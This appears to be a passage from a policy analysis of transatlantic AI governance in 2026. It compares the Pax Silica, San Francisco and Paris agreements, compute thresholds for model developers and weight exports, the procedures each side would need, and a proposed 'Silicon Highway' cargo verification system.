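Two other agreements from the autumn of 2026 deal more directly with AI models, but neither is known to contain a compute threshold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, consists of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but gave no figure for training compute. The Paris Call of 9 November, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) appears to reproduce in full, contains no threshold. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating "frontier models", without specifying which models qualify, as well as a standard format for publishing results and a public repository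 of testing tools similar to one the Council promised in 2022.

| Agreement | EU's position | Main subject | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade statement, August 2025 | One of the two parties | Tariffs, energy, chips | None |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Signed in June 2026 | AI supply chains | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Not among the ten first signatories | Sensitive technology and infrastructure | None reported |
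| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Not a signatory, but Finland, France and the Netherlands signed | Testing, incidents and risk management | None |

Britain and Japan are the only governments on both November lists. The United States signed only in San Francisco, and France signed only in Paris.

### The American case and the European case

The American case for Pax Silica starts from how concentrated the chip supply chain is. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. The United States designs the best AI chips but depends on Taiwan to make them, on the Netherlands for lithography and on China for refined minerals, so it cannot protect the chain alone. A group of countries that each hold part of the chain can act faster than a forum whose members have little in common. Helberg has said that groups such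 as the G7 and G20 were unsuited to the task, according to a Financial Times summary in Libero 24x7's *EU joins US pact to break reliance on Chinese AI supply chains*.

Washington also has a reasonable argument for leaving binding rules on models out of the group. Capabilities change so quickly that the EU's threshold is becoming outdated, and 25 governments would find it very hard to revise a figure they had negotiated together. If the United States sells its most advanced chips to its partners, it also has good reason to ask how they will stop those chips from reaching China.

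The European case is about predictability and law. Since January 2025 the United States has divided the EU's members into two groups, dropped that division, and barred all foreigners from two American AI models for 18 days. European companies plan data centres years ahead and need firmer assurances than goodwill. When one partner controls most of the technology, vague terms favour that partner because it will usually interpret them. An elected parliament also voted for the AI Act, and the Commission has no right to trade it for chips.

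The Americans are convincing on physical goods, but they offer European regulators no way to judge how dangerous a model is. The Europeans are right to want clear criteria, but they have less bargaining power than they would like. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, notes that the EU's plans for its own chips and AI infrastructure are well ahead of its ability to build them.

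### Who would have to act

If the EU and the US agreed on 10^26 operations as the common threshold for both developers' duties and exports of model weights, they would need four separate procedures to put it into effect.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties | The Commission amends the AI Act's threshold, and the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can object | The president issues a new order, with uncertain legal authority, or Congress passes a law |
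| Exports of model weights | The EU adds an entry to its common list, or member states add one to their national lists | The Bureau of Industry and Security issues a new rule |

The European Commission could raise the AI Act's compute threshold only on grounds of technological progress, and it would need the member states' agreement to change export controls. Russia could veto a proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

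A US administration can act much faster, but the next one can undo its work just as quickly, as happened to both of Biden's compute thresholds. An act of Congress would last longer. Without one, a federal negotiator can offer the EU only the states' thresholds, and cannot promise that California or New York will keep theirs.

The Trump administration does not want a general threshold. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI declaration under Pax Silica that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The administration is willing to restrict particular models, as it did with Anthropic's that same month. Restricting models case by case leaves it freer to act than a shared threshold would.

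### Why trust matters even for a number

Scott considers the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 the turning point for European officials. Greenland belongs to Denmark, an EU member and NATO ally. Although unrelated to AI, the attempt strengthened the view in Brussels that relying on American technology was risky. The distrust is mutual, since Trump has accused the EU of using Silicon Valley as a source of easy money.

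Scott also finds that the two sides' policies on AI, children's safety and competition are moving closer together, even though neither will admit it. This is only partly true of compute thresholds. California and New York have adopted rules that resemble the EU's, but the federal government has moved away from them.

A government can copy another's compute threshold without trusting that government, but enforcing it together requires trust. The Commission would often need American help to check how much compute a developer had used, and the United States would want to know that European officials were not passing on its companies' secrets or using the figures to build a case for fines. Without cooperation on verification, the two would share a threshold but continue to enforce it separately.

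### Tracking cargo instead of models

Pax Silica's first practical projects have little to do with classifying models. In March 2026 the US State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million to a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would begin in Panama and could later expand to other countries. Shippers would attach cryptographic proof to their records, software would flag suspicious consignments, and customs would clear trusted cargo faster. The department proposed to spend up to $50 million on the system, but by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract or started work.

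If it works, the system could help with the diversion of goods through third countries, a problem the Council's export control group had worked on. An official could notice that a crate of AI chips bound for one buyer had changed course in Panama. But the check ends when the chips arrive, so it cannot show who uses them afterwards, as full end-use monitoring would, or how many operations a customer performs to train a model. It also cannot track model weights, which do not pass through ports.

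Pax Silica's membership also shows that the group has little to do with model rules. The EU and South Korea have different compute thresholds, and both signed the declaration without changing them. The San Francisco working group on technology security would be the most natural place to discuss a common control on model weights, but neither the EU nor the United States currently has a control on weights in force.
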